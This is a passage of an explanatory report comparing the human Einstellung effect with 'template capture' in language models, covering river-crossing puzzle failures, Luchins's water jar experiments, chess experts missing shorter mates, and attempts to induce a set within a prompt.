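# Mental set and template capture in language model reasoning

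## What a mental set is, and what template capture means

A mental set is a tendency to solve a problem in a particular way because that way has worked before. Mental sets are mostly useful because they save people from working everything out from scratch. They cause errors when a problem looks like earlier ones but is different. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make errors that look much like these.

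A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across the river. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer leaves the wolf alone with the goat, the wolf eats the goat, and the goat will do the same to the cabbage. The puzzle goes back at least to the ninth century, and the solution takes seven crossings:

1. The farmer takes the goat over.
2. The farmer returns alone.
3. The farmer takes the wolf over.
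4. The farmer brings the goat back.
5. The farmer takes the cabbage over.
6. The farmer returns alone.
7. The farmer takes the goat over again.

Even if any of the passengers could be left together, taking three across one at a time would take five crossings. The extra two come from the trick in step 4, where the farmer has to take the goat back because it can't stay with the wolf while he fetches the cabbage.

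Now suppose a farmer and a goat are at the river with a boat that holds both. Since there is no wolf or cabbage to plan around, they cross together in one trip.

Mind Matters (2024), a news site, published ChatGPT's answer to a question of this kind about a man, a goat and a boat. In it, the man takes the goat across, returns alone, and finally takes "the cabbage" across, although the question mentioned no cabbage. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a similar puzzle, in which a farmer has two chickens and a boat that holds one person and two animals. Models of the time sometimes gave five crossings as the minimum.

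Those models are old, and their answers shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. *GIM* (2026), a set of test problems, includes a much harder variant of the same puzzle. You weigh 60 kg, the raft carries 70 kg, the wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage and a dove weigh 1 kg each, and holding the dove gives 5 kg of lift. Three crossings are enough, because the dove's lift lets the wolf and the cabbage travel together while the goat waits. Four leading models from spring 2026 averaged 0.796 on this problem, with graders giving partial credit. That is a good score on a problem that requires real calculation, but an average of partial credits can't show how often a model fell back on the classic solution.

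### Definitions

When a mental set does harm, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a setting or an attitude. The harm can be a wrong answer, or a clumsy solution that hides a better one. In Luchins's classic water jar experiments, people who had practised one method for measuring out water kept using it on problems with a much shorter solution. The farmer with the chickens is a borderline case. Five crossings do get everybody over the river, and the answer is wrong only because the question asks for the minimum.

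Template capture is the corresponding error in a language model, in which the model applies a familiar solution to a problem that doesn't fit it, even though the model can solve the same problem when it is worded differently. The phrase is a working label, not an established term. The definition requires that the model can solve the reworded problem because otherwise every failure on a modified puzzle would count, including failures by models that can't reason well enough.

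This report uses four related terms. The original problem is the well-known one, whose solution the model probably saw in training, though outsiders can seldom inspect the training text to confirm this. The altered problem is a near copy, changed so that the familiar solution no longer applies. The old answer is the correct answer to the original, given wrongly to the altered problem. For the farmer and the goat, it would be seven crossings. A reworded control has the same logic as the altered problem in a different setting. A control for the goat problem could ask how many lift rides a porter and a suitcase need to reach the sixth floor if the lift holds both. A model that answers "one" about the suitcase but "seven" about the goat can do the reasoning that the goat problem requires.

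Researchers have given this sort of error a new name nearly every time they have found it, and the names differ slightly in scope. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use "recitation" for cases where the model repeats the usual solution to a simple problem, ignoring a changed condition. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for memorised solutions, or spurious justifications, that don't fit the altered puzzle. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the narrower term "reasoning rigidity", which applies only where the model has understood the conditions and then overrides them.

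Context corruption is broader than any of these. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, define it as wrong or superfluous material carried over from the original puzzle or its solution, and they count it even when the final answer is correct. They use the term delirium for the extreme case, in which the model gives almost exactly the original solution and ends with a wrong answer. Rates of context corruption and reasoning rigidity therefore measure different things and are not directly comparable.

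### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes how probable each possible next token is. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) describes this output as a probability distribution over the next token, given a prefix. In training by next-token prediction, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers usually follow this with further training on instructions and worked answers. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model.

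The text that a user supplies is the prompt. The model computes its probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. An opening such as "First, the farmer takes the goat across and returns" therefore changes the probability of the text that follows.

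A famous puzzle might mislead a model for this reason. The training text probably contains many copies of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, nearly all followed by some version of the seven-step solution. An altered prompt with a farmer, a river, a goat and a boat shares most of its words with those copies, so the few tokens that should change the answer have to outweigh the rest. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report that several researchers attribute errors of this kind to next-token training, arguing that it rewards completing patterns over deliberate reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but the same training also produced models that get the altered puzzle right, so it can't by itself predict which models will fail or on which puzzles.

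Many models write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. A user can get a short trace from an ordinary model by asking it to think step by step. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long trace before answering, which takes far more computation per question than answering at once. Some models let the user choose between the two modes.

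A long trace could either reduce template capture or reinforce it. It gives the model room to compare the problem in the prompt with the familiar one, but also to write out more of the familiar solution, each line of which becomes input for the next.

### Four causes of a wrong answer

A wrong answer to an altered problem can have at least four causes, which call for different remedies. The answer alone is not enough to identify the cause.

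The model may be unable to do the reasoning at all. The wrong answer about the goat can't alone rule this out, however easy the problem looks, which is why the reworded control is needed. Malek and colleagues wrote such controls for some of their puzzles, and every model they tested did better on the controls than on the altered puzzles. Inability therefore can't fully explain their results, but it may explain part of them, since the models also got some of the controls wrong.

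The model may instead miss the change. It then answers the original problem, and its trace doesn't include the fact that the boat holds both. Jang and colleagues describe a pattern like this, in which a model uses only part of the instructions. To distinguish it from rigidity, they had another model judge whether the stated conditions appeared in the opening of each trace.

A third possibility is that the model notices the change, meaning only that the changed detail appears in its trace, but dismisses it as a slip. Jang and colleagues call this input distrust. In their most striking example, the model was told explicitly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs). It treated this as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

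Such a reading is sometimes reasonable. People do mistype questions, and an assistant that silently repairs an obvious mistake is often doing what the user wants. Yan and colleagues tested how much this explains by telling models that the questions were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered problems rose somewhat for most models but remained far below scores on the originals. Mistaking the change for a typing error can therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them unless the models also disregarded the assurance.

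In the last and strangest cause, the model notices the change, accepts it, and follows the old solution anyway. Malek and colleagues give an example from another river-crossing problem. In the original, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg have 20 kg of supplies and a boat that carries 100 kg. In the altered version, the boat carries 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg together, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, added up the weights correctly and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that "they can't all go at once because the boat can only carry 300kg" and gave a solution with five crossings, in which the lighter passengers went back and forth.

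The old answer, for the 100 kg boat, was nine crossings, not five, and two of the loads in Claude's plan, 170 kg and 120 kg, would have been too heavy for that boat. Claude reused the original method, in which light passengers keep bringing the boat back for the others. Looking only for old answers would miss this case, and a reader who checked only whether the trace mentions the new limit would expect a correct answer.

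A model can recognise the original puzzle and still solve the variant correctly. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) tests a prompting method that takes the model through a long checklist before it answers. In one of its problems, the farmer has a boat with three separate compartments. The model writes that the original typically takes several trips, then concludes that one trip is enough with this boat.

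Template capture, as defined above, excludes the model that can't do the reasoning and includes the other three cases. The lines between those three are not sharp, because they depend on what a trace contains, and a trace is only evidence about the computation that produced the answer. A model might represent the boat's size internally without writing it down, or write it down without the words affecting what follows.

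### Likeness in behaviour or in cause

A person with a mental set and a model under template capture both give a practised solution to a problem that calls for a different one, but the causes may differ. In the water jar experiments, a few practice problems in one sitting are enough to create the set. A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so any readiness to use a practised solution on the goat and boat puzzle comes from training, unless earlier text in the same prompt can also create a set.

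Song and colleagues offer two general explanations for reasoning failures that resemble known human phenomena. Models may lack an ability people have, such as inhibitory control, the capacity to hold back a habitual response when the situation has changed. Or they may reproduce human biases, in part because the text they learn from contains them. The second explanation seems weak for the river crossing. Hardly anyone has written that a farmer and a goat need seven trips in a boat that holds both, so there is little human error of that kind to copy. If the first explanation is right, template capture is at most related to Einstellung, not the same effect, since people show the Einstellung effect even though they have inhibitory control.

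Similar mistakes in people and models don't establish that the mistakes have the same cause. In people, the claim about Einstellung is that a practised solution interferes with finding another that they could otherwise find. The equivalent in a model would be that a familiar solution suppresses reasoning the model would otherwise have carried out. Success on a reworded control is only initial evidence of this.

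## Luchins's water jar experiments

The best-known evidence that a practised method can keep people from finding a better one comes from arithmetic puzzles about jars of water. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the experiments in 1942 in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*. He and Edith Luchins covered the later ones in a 1959 book, *Rigidity of Behavior*. According to Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951), two psychologists in Berlin, Zener and Duncker, had already got people used to solving problems in one way between 1925 and 1930, and found that these people usually overlooked an obvious solution to the next problem. They never published the work. Luchins turned the idea into a fixed series of problems and gave it to thousands of people.

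### The eleven problems

Each problem gives the capacities of two or three jars and an amount of water to measure out. The jars have no markings, so a person can only fill them and pour from one to another. In the warm-up problem, the jars hold 29 and 3 units and the target is 20. The solution is to fill the large jar and pour off 3 units three times.

Five training problems follow. In the first, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The person fills B, pours out enough to fill A, which leaves 106, and then fills C twice, which leaves 100:

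$$127 - 21 - 2 \times 3 = 100$$

The same rule, B − A − 2C, solves the other four training problems. Both the rule and a shorter method solve the two critical problems that follow. Only the shorter method solves the next problem, called the extinction problem. Luchins meant this problem to break the habit of using the rule, and he used two more critical problems to test whether it had.

*同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (Nihei, 2006), a Japanese replication, reprints the values of the original series. The table shows the first training problem and all the problems after training.

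| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 7 (critical) | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 8 (critical) | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 9 (extinction) | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10 (critical) | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 11 (critical) | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

The materials have small flaws. Nihei points out that B − 9C also solves the first training problem, and that six fillings of C give the 18 units in problem 8. Another training problem, with jars of 9, 42 and 6 and a target of 21, can be solved with A + 2C. Some people may therefore have finished the training without relying on the rule, which would make the measured effect slightly too small. *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, by Winter and Ohlsson, did find that people used several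 strategies on the task, and that mental set was related to how specific a strategy was.

### What Luchins found

Nearly everyone in a comparison group that skipped the five training problems used the short methods on the critical problems, while trained people mostly did not. Shulman reports that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two critical problems used the long rule, and more than 60% still did after the extinction problem. The summary figures usually quoted from Luchins's work are similar, with the long rule used in 83% of solutions to the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64% of trained people failed, compared with about 5% of untrained people.

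The 5% shows that people easily find 28 − 3 when they haven't just practised another solution. Researchers who test language models seldom have an untrained group, since the training data of nearly every large model probably includes the famous puzzles. They have to use reworded controls instead, which are a weaker comparison because their wording differs from that of the altered problem. Luchins could give both groups exactly the same problem.

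Low ability doesn't seem to explain the result either. Among 483 children in the early experiments, Luchins found no significant relation between IQ and the effect, and the children who showed it had IQs from 51 to 160.

### Inefficiency and error

Solving problem 7 as 49 − 23 − 6 correctly gives 20 units of water but takes a few more pourings than necessary, so critical problems like this one measure inefficiency. In the extinction problem, the rule gives 42 units when the target is 25, so that problem measures error.

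Most altered puzzles that researchers give to language models resemble the extinction problem, since the old answer is wrong. The 64% is therefore a better human figure than the 83% to compare with a model's rate of old answers.

Instructions can make a long solution count as an error even when it works. In *Mind the Trap*, a study of mindfulness and mental rigidity, the experimenters told participants to apply the simplest and shortest solution, so a long answer to a critical problem broke the instructions even if its arithmetic was right. Similarly, the puzzle about the farmer and two chickens asks for the minimum number of crossings, so an answer with unnecessary crossings is wrong even if it gets everyone across.

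Even the extinction problem does not fully match template capture. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, which reviews some of this work, describes trained people taking longer to find the solution or not finding it at all. A person who tries the rule and gets 42 can see that the answer is wrong and may be stuck, whereas a model under template capture usually presents its ill-fitting solution as correct.

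### Warnings and time pressure

Luchins told some of the children to write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, just before the critical ones. More than half of the people who got this warning used the simplest solution on the remaining problems, a real improvement, but a large minority carried on as before. Some of the children took the phrase as just a few more words to remember, and the wording didn't specify what they might be blind to.

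Other remedies did worse. Luchins and Luchins wrote in a 1950 abstract, which Psychology Software Tools reprints, that their attempts to prevent or weaken the set had been "on the whole" quite ineffective. Shulman reports that even using real jars and water didn't help much, and that the Luchinses blamed attitudes to arithmetic that people brought to the experiment.

Time pressure made the effect much stronger. Experimenters told an elementary-school class that the test was timed, that the principal and teachers would review the results, and that it would count towards grades. During the test they remarked on how slow the children were compared with younger ones, and some of the children were in tears. Only three of the 98 children solved the extinction problem, a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% without the pressure. The rate of long solutions rose from 70% to 98%.

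This procedure combined a time limit with fear and humiliation, so we can't tell which of them caused the rigidity. Shulman describes a 1950 experiment by Rokeach that varied only the time between seeing a problem and writing the solution. Less time led to more rigid solutions, so lack of time seems to be enough on its own. College students under time pressure also stuck to the rule, even when Luchins had told them beforehand to use the direct method.

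Stress doesn't always affect both measures. In another experiment that Shulman summarises, Harris put people under emotional stress by criticising them or giving them an unsolvable problem. They had more trouble with the extinction problem than the control group, but didn't give long solutions more often on the critical problem. The stress apparently made it harder for people to abandon the rule once it had failed, without making them more likely to adopt it.

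### Later replications

Luchins remarked that the number of training problems makes no difference once a person has solved one. In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this claim on 81 undergraduates who had never heard of the task. They randomly assigned each student to solve between 0 and 40 training problems, followed by the usual critical and extinction problems.

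| Training problems | Short method on both of the first two critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong and that flexibility declines as practice increases. Luchins was at least close on the critical problems, where a single training problem accounts for most of the drop. On the extinction problem, failures became common only after 20 or more problems. The groups were small. Judging from the percentages, each had between 9 and 21 students, and the 43% is six students out of fourteen.

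The students with five training problems had about the same practice as Luchins's participants, and all eleven of them solved the extinction problem. In Luchins's experiments, 56% of young adults failed it. If that were the true failure rate here, all eleven students in a group this size would succeed about once in 8,000 groups. Something other than practice must have differed, perhaps schooling or the fact that these students worked alone in cubicles. After training, the failure rate on a problem that takes one subtraction ranges from 0% to 97% across these experiments, depending on practice and pressure, so there is no single human baseline to compare a model with.

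Nihei gave a shortened and slightly modified version of Luchins's test to science students at one Japanese university, with four, two or no training problems before two critical ones. In 1988, 9 of 41 students found the short method both times after four training problems, 21 of 49 after two, and 27 of 39 after none. In 2003, the corresponding figures were 1 of 31, 2 of 31 and 13 of 30. Training reduced flexibility in every year tested. But more than half of the untrained students in 2003 also missed the short method at least once, whereas almost none of Luchins's untrained participants did. Showing a mental set therefore requires a comparison with an untrained group, because people may use a long solution without one.

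The effect also appears in ordinary school arithmetic. In *Inducing mental set constrains procedural flexibility and conceptual understanding in mathematics*, DeCaro (2016) gave equations to 41 undergraduates and then to 87 fifth and sixth graders. Some equations, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + _, took several steps: adding the left side to get 21, then subtracting 3 to get 18. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + _, had a shortcut, because the sevens cancel and only 5 and 9 need to be added. Everyone solved the same problems, but one group began with the multistep type and the other with the shortcut type.

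Those who began with the multistep problems used the shortcut less often when it was available. They also did worse on a later test of their flexibility with procedures and their understanding of equations. Since only the order differed, unequal practice can't explain the result. However, the long method still gives the right answer on all of DeCaro's shortcut problems, as it does on Luchins's critical problems. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set? (2025)*, a study of mental sets in language models, cites this work.

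### Is a mental set irrational?

Luchins regarded mechanised problem solving as a danger, in which "the habit masters the individual". Shulman objected in 1951 that someone who has practised the long rule can apply it to a critical problem in a few seconds, and that looking for a shorter method would probably take more time than the shorter method saves. On this view, people who keep using the rule are acting sensibly, and the experimenter is wrong to count it against them.

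In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, Binz and Schulz (2022) turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it on data from Luchins's various conditions. In their model, people start with preferences formed by experience and adjust them to the current problem as far as time allows. The model assumes that people prefer simple solutions, avoid mental effort, and learn what kind of problem to expect. Binz and Schulz found that it reproduced all the effects they examined, including those of time pressure, but only with all of these assumptions.

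A common form for models of this kind makes the reasoning easier to see. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a person would choose method $a$ from habit alone, $U(a)$ the value of the method on the present problem, and $\beta$ a measure of how much thinking the person can afford. The probability of choosing $a$ is then

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{\beta U(a)}.$$

When $\beta$ is near zero, the choice depends mostly on habit. Suppose training has made the long rule 19 times as probable as the short method. Both work on a critical problem, so let the short method be worth 1 and the long rule 0.9. The short method becomes the more likely choice only when $e^{0.1\beta}$ exceeds 19, which requires $\beta$ above about 29. On the extinction problem, the long rule fails and is worth 0, so any $\beta$ above about 2.9 is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why a person with limited time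 might reasonably keep the rule on critical problems and still drop it when it fails.

The extinction failures are the natural reply to Shulman's objection. Saving time can't justify using a rule that gives the wrong amount of water, so the simple claim that people keep the rule because it works can't explain these failures. But they don't refute Binz and Schulz. A model of this form will also make errors on the extinction problem after enough practice or with little enough time, and Crooks and McNeil, like Luchins, found most of the errors under those conditions. The errors would then result from a habit that usually saves effort.

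If the effort of searching stops people from finding an alternative, those who fail should search little or not at all. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* supports this for a different task, concluding that participants could detect the alternative and that the set came from how they understood the problem and how willing they were to explore.

Think-aloud studies suggest that the rational account is wrong. In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found that the effect was as large in participants who talked through the water jar problems as in a silent group. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people in such think-aloud protocols do look for another solution but keep starting with the wrong element. This looks like interference from the practised solution, since these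 people are already making the effort to search. A defender of the rational account could answer that starting with familiar elements is itself a way to search with little effort. That may be true over many problems, but the habit could still cause an error on a particular one.

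## Chess experts who miss the better move

Luchins used practice problems to create a mental set in his participants, but strong chess players already have one from years of learning patterns. When a position contains a familiar pattern, the matching moves come to mind. A language model's tendency to answer a river puzzle with seven crossings likewise comes from training, before the conversation begins. Chess is therefore a closer human comparison than the water jars, although players learn from games and study, not from predicting text.

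Chess players have ratings calculated from their results against each other. The Elo scale has a mean of about 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so researchers can express the harm done by a mental set as a loss of playing strength.

### A familiar mate and a shorter one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed players a position in which White can force checkmate in two ways. One is the smothered mate, which takes five moves and which all young players learn. White sacrifices the queen to force a black piece to block the king's last escape square, then mates with a knight. The other takes only three moves but is less familiar. Both start with the same queen check, so players have to picture the position after that move to see where the two lines diverge.

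In the control position, Black's bishop is on a different square, where it guards a square that White's knight needs. The smothered mate no longer works, but the three-move mate still does.

The idea came from experiments Saariluoma published in 1990. He gave 12 players four smothered-mate problems as practice, and 10 of the players then missed a shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues left out the practice because skilled players already know the pattern. They told 34 experts to find the shortest way to win, gave them unlimited time and asked them to think aloud. Anyone who missed the short mate then got the control position. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only the control position.

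| Level | Mean rating | Found the short mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International Master | 2443 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Master | 2305 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Candidate Master | 2129 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 1 of 8 |
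| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0 of 8 |

All the experts who missed the short mate found it once the bishop had moved, so the mate itself was not too hard for them.

To measure the loss, Bilalić and colleagues compared the experts' results with those of weaker players who didn't have the smothered mate to distract them. International Masters roughly matched Class A players, Masters matched Class B players, and Candidate Masters matched Class C players. Each gap is about 600 rating points, or three standard deviations. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3%.

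The last of these comparisons is weak, because both groups scored zero and even weaker players would presumably have done the same. A second experiment gives a better estimate. It used four other positions, each with a familiar move and a better but less familiar one. Players had to find the best move within five minutes. The strongest group, made up of Grandmasters and International Masters, found 92% of the best moves, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. On the control versions, Class A, B and C players found 91%, 66% and 47%. The loss was again about three standard deviations, and perhaps slightly more for the Candidate Masters.

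Other experts overestimated how many players would find the shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 strong players both mates in the first position and asked how many of their peers would find the shorter one. The players guessed 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 18% and 0%. One player said that "no Master would miss" the shorter mate.

### Did they stop too soon?

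The players were asked for the shortest win, and all of them kept looking briefly after spotting the smothered mate, although in a real game a player who has found a forced mate has little reason to look for another. The Grandmasters found the short mate after a median of 7 seconds, and the players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9.

Successful and unsuccessful players searched for about the same time, so Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the stronger players didn't succeed by trying harder. That seems right, but the others might still have succeeded if they had continued. Candidate Masters took two minutes on average to find the same mate in the control position, so eight seconds may have been too short for them. If so, the familiar solution hurt them partly by making a longer search seem unnecessary.

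The familiar solution also seems to slow people down after it has stopped working. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, compared two groups of similar strength on the control position. Players who saw it first took 37 seconds to find the mate, while those who had already failed on the other position took 78, even though they knew the control position better. Stopping early can't explain the delay, because these players kept going until they found the mate.

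### Where the players looked

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded players' eye movements to see what the players were doing during the search. The researchers tested a new group of Candidate Masters on each position. The group given the position with both mates had only five players, according to a magazine article of the same title by Bilalić and McLeod (2014).

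The researchers picked out three squares that matter only for the smothered mate and four that matter only for the shorter mate. They measured how long each player looked at them in the first ten seconds, the last five, and four equal periods in between. None of the players in the group whose position allowed both mates found the shorter one. They all said they had looked for it, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the others. The control group at first looked at both sets of squares about equally, then began to concentrate on the squares of the shorter mate shortly before announcing the solution.

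Bilalić and colleagues explain the result as a loop:

1. A familiar feature of the position activates a schema, meaning stored knowledge of how to deal with positions of that kind.
2. The schema directs attention to the features that matter for its own solution.
3. The player therefore takes in more information that fits the solution and less that doesn't.
4. The solution looks better supported than it is, and the player has even less reason to look elsewhere.

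The patterns a chess expert recognizes usually steer attention to the right pieces. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which experts looked more at the pieces relevant to the best move than intermediate players did. The difference appeared within the first five fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot). The same ability would mislead an expert when the pattern suggests the wrong move.

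Gaze alone doesn't prove that the loop causes the failure, though. A player who can't think of another mate has little reason to look at its squares, so the fixed gaze could be a result of the failure. The squares were also close together, and experts are good at taking in patterns with their peripheral vision, so they may have seen the squares of the short mate without looking directly at them.

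In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating) on positions where the best move was in a different part of the board from the familiar one. In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the region around it, whereas the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away.

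Looking time is still an ambiguous measure. The experts who found the better move returned to the familiar region often but briefly, apparently to work out how their new move would affect the pieces there. Sheridan and Reingold therefore recommend counting visits as well as measuring total time. A more direct test of the attention account would be to make players look elsewhere and see whether they then find the better move, but neither experiment did this.

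### When the familiar move is a mistake

The smothered mate wins the game, so missing the shorter mate is only inefficient, like using the long rule on Luchins's critical problems. Sheridan and Reingold also included three positions closer to Luchins's extinction problem, in which the familiar solution fails. Each resembled a well-known mate, but one of Black's pieces prevented it, and the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from that part of the board. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players took the bad outcome as feedback that they needed another idea.

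This protection depends on seeing that the move is bad. In one of the four positions from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move loses the game by force, yet three of the 12 strongest players and most of the Candidate Masters failed to find the better move. In Sheridan and Reingold's first position, 16 players chose the familiar move. Two experts and four novices among them had recognised the pattern but missed the defence, and hadn't ruled out checkmate, although there was none.

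The chess results suggest that a wrong familiar solution does the most harm when it is hard to check or the solver doesn't check it. A puzzle in which a farmer and a goat cross a river in a boat that holds both should therefore be easy, since the check takes one step. If a model still answers seven crossings, it is more like the players who saw a mate that wasn't there than those who settled for a slow mate.

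### Does expertise make people rigid?

The strongest players resisted the effect best. In the first experiment, each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the short mate by 3.67. In the second, the factor was 1.82. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the first position to some players weaker than Candidate Masters, and all of them missed the short mate. The familiar solution hurt the experts' performance, but they still did no worse than weaker players.

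The perfect score of the six Grandmasters probably exaggerates their immunity, since the curve Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the results gives an average Grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the short mate. In the second experiment, the strongest players also saw the best move immediately about half the time, so they had no familiar idea to resist then. But when they didn't see it immediately, they usually found it later. On three of the positions, they did so in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

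A third experiment tested 12 specialists in one opening. They first solved a position in which a standard plan works, then one in which a bishop on a different square makes the plan bad. In the final position, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, so the plan worked again. Four of the five Grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the plan but rejected it, because they applied the exception they had learned to a position where it no longer held.

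Evidence on the other side comes from word puzzles. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reports three experiments in which knowledge of a subject acted as a mental set, and *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) describes two such experiments in detail. People see three words and have to find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. For "plate", "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home". For "plate", "broken" and "shot", it is "glass", but anyone who knows baseball is likely to think of "home plate" first.

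Wiley tested 24 undergraduates and divided them by their score on a baseball quiz. Both groups solved half of the neutral puzzles. On the misleading ones, those who knew more about baseball solved 15% and the others solved 40%. In chess, players with less knowledge did not do better than experts on the same problems.

Bilalić and colleagues object that knowing baseball doesn't make someone an expert on word association. Wiley also cautions that the experiments didn't test experts on problems in their own field. The two sets of results are compatible if flexibility depends on how well people know the better solution compared with the familiar one. Learning more chess includes learning more of the unusual checkmates, while learning more about baseball makes "home" come to mind faster but doesn't help people think of "glass". On this view, further training would make a solver more flexible only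 if it also covered the less familiar solutions.

Wiley's second experiment suggests that a set from long experience is harder to overcome than one created in the laboratory. Among people who knew little about baseball, seeing the wrong answers in a supposed memory task lowered scores on misleading puzzles from 46% to 32%. They improved more on a second attempt if they did other tasks first, whereas people who knew baseball well improved more if they tried again immediately. Wiley's explanation is that a recent association fades during a break, but the puzzle reactivates long-held knowledge each time. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment spread 40 people over eight conditions. If the same distinction applies to language models, starting a new conversation would remove a set created by earlier text but not one from training.

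### Sincere reports of a biased search

The players in the eye-tracking experiment were apparently sincere. They were shocked when Bilalić and McLeod told them that the short mate had also been possible in the first position. One insisted that it must have been a different problem, because "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

The players' reports were partly accurate. Players in the first experiment said they had noticed the smothered mate and wanted a shorter one, and there is no reason to doubt them. In Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, the experts who found the better move said they had ruled out a mate in one corner and then looked elsewhere, which matches their eye movements. People seem to know what they are trying to do, but they don't always know which parts of the problem they are neglecting.

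Any solver whose first idea influences what it examines next could show the same gap between what it reports and what it examined, unless its reports also draw on a record of what it examined. "I looked for a shorter way and found none" would then be good evidence that the solver tried, but poor evidence that no shorter way exists. The same caution applies to statements in a model's reasoning trace about considering alternatives. Bilalić and colleagues could expose the gap only because, besides the players' own reports, they had a record of where the players looked and a second position in which the same players found the mate they had missed.

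## Attempts to create a set within a session

Luchins created a mental set in people with only five practice problems. For a language model, such practice has to come as text in the prompt. This could plausibly work because models readily learn patterns from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning, and a pattern that helps with one problem might make the next one harder to solve.

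The effect of practice problems should be easier to test in models than in people. People cannot forget the practice at will, so Luchins had to compare trained people with a separate untrained group. A model without a memory feature carries nothing over into a new conversation, so researchers can give the same model the same test problem with and without the practice problems.

The obvious experiment would be to give models Luchins's water jar series with new numbers, since they have probably seen the old ones. No one seems to have published such a test. Zhong, Song and Li (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, reviewed 101 studies that gave models classic psychological tasks, and the work they list on mental sets doesn't include the water jars. They argue that planning puzzles, including water jug problems, are hard to give to models because the solver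 has to act, watch the result and adjust. But Luchins's problems need only a line of arithmetic, so that can't explain why the test is missing. The review left out studies of models that use external tools, and it may have missed others. The available evidence comes from experiments that share only some features with Luchins's.

### Red herrings

In *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) tested models on the Connecting Wall, a round of the British quiz show *Only Connect* in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four. Each wall has only one solution but contains red herrings, which are clues that seem to belong together but don't. In one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro suggest a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst, which are all gay villages.

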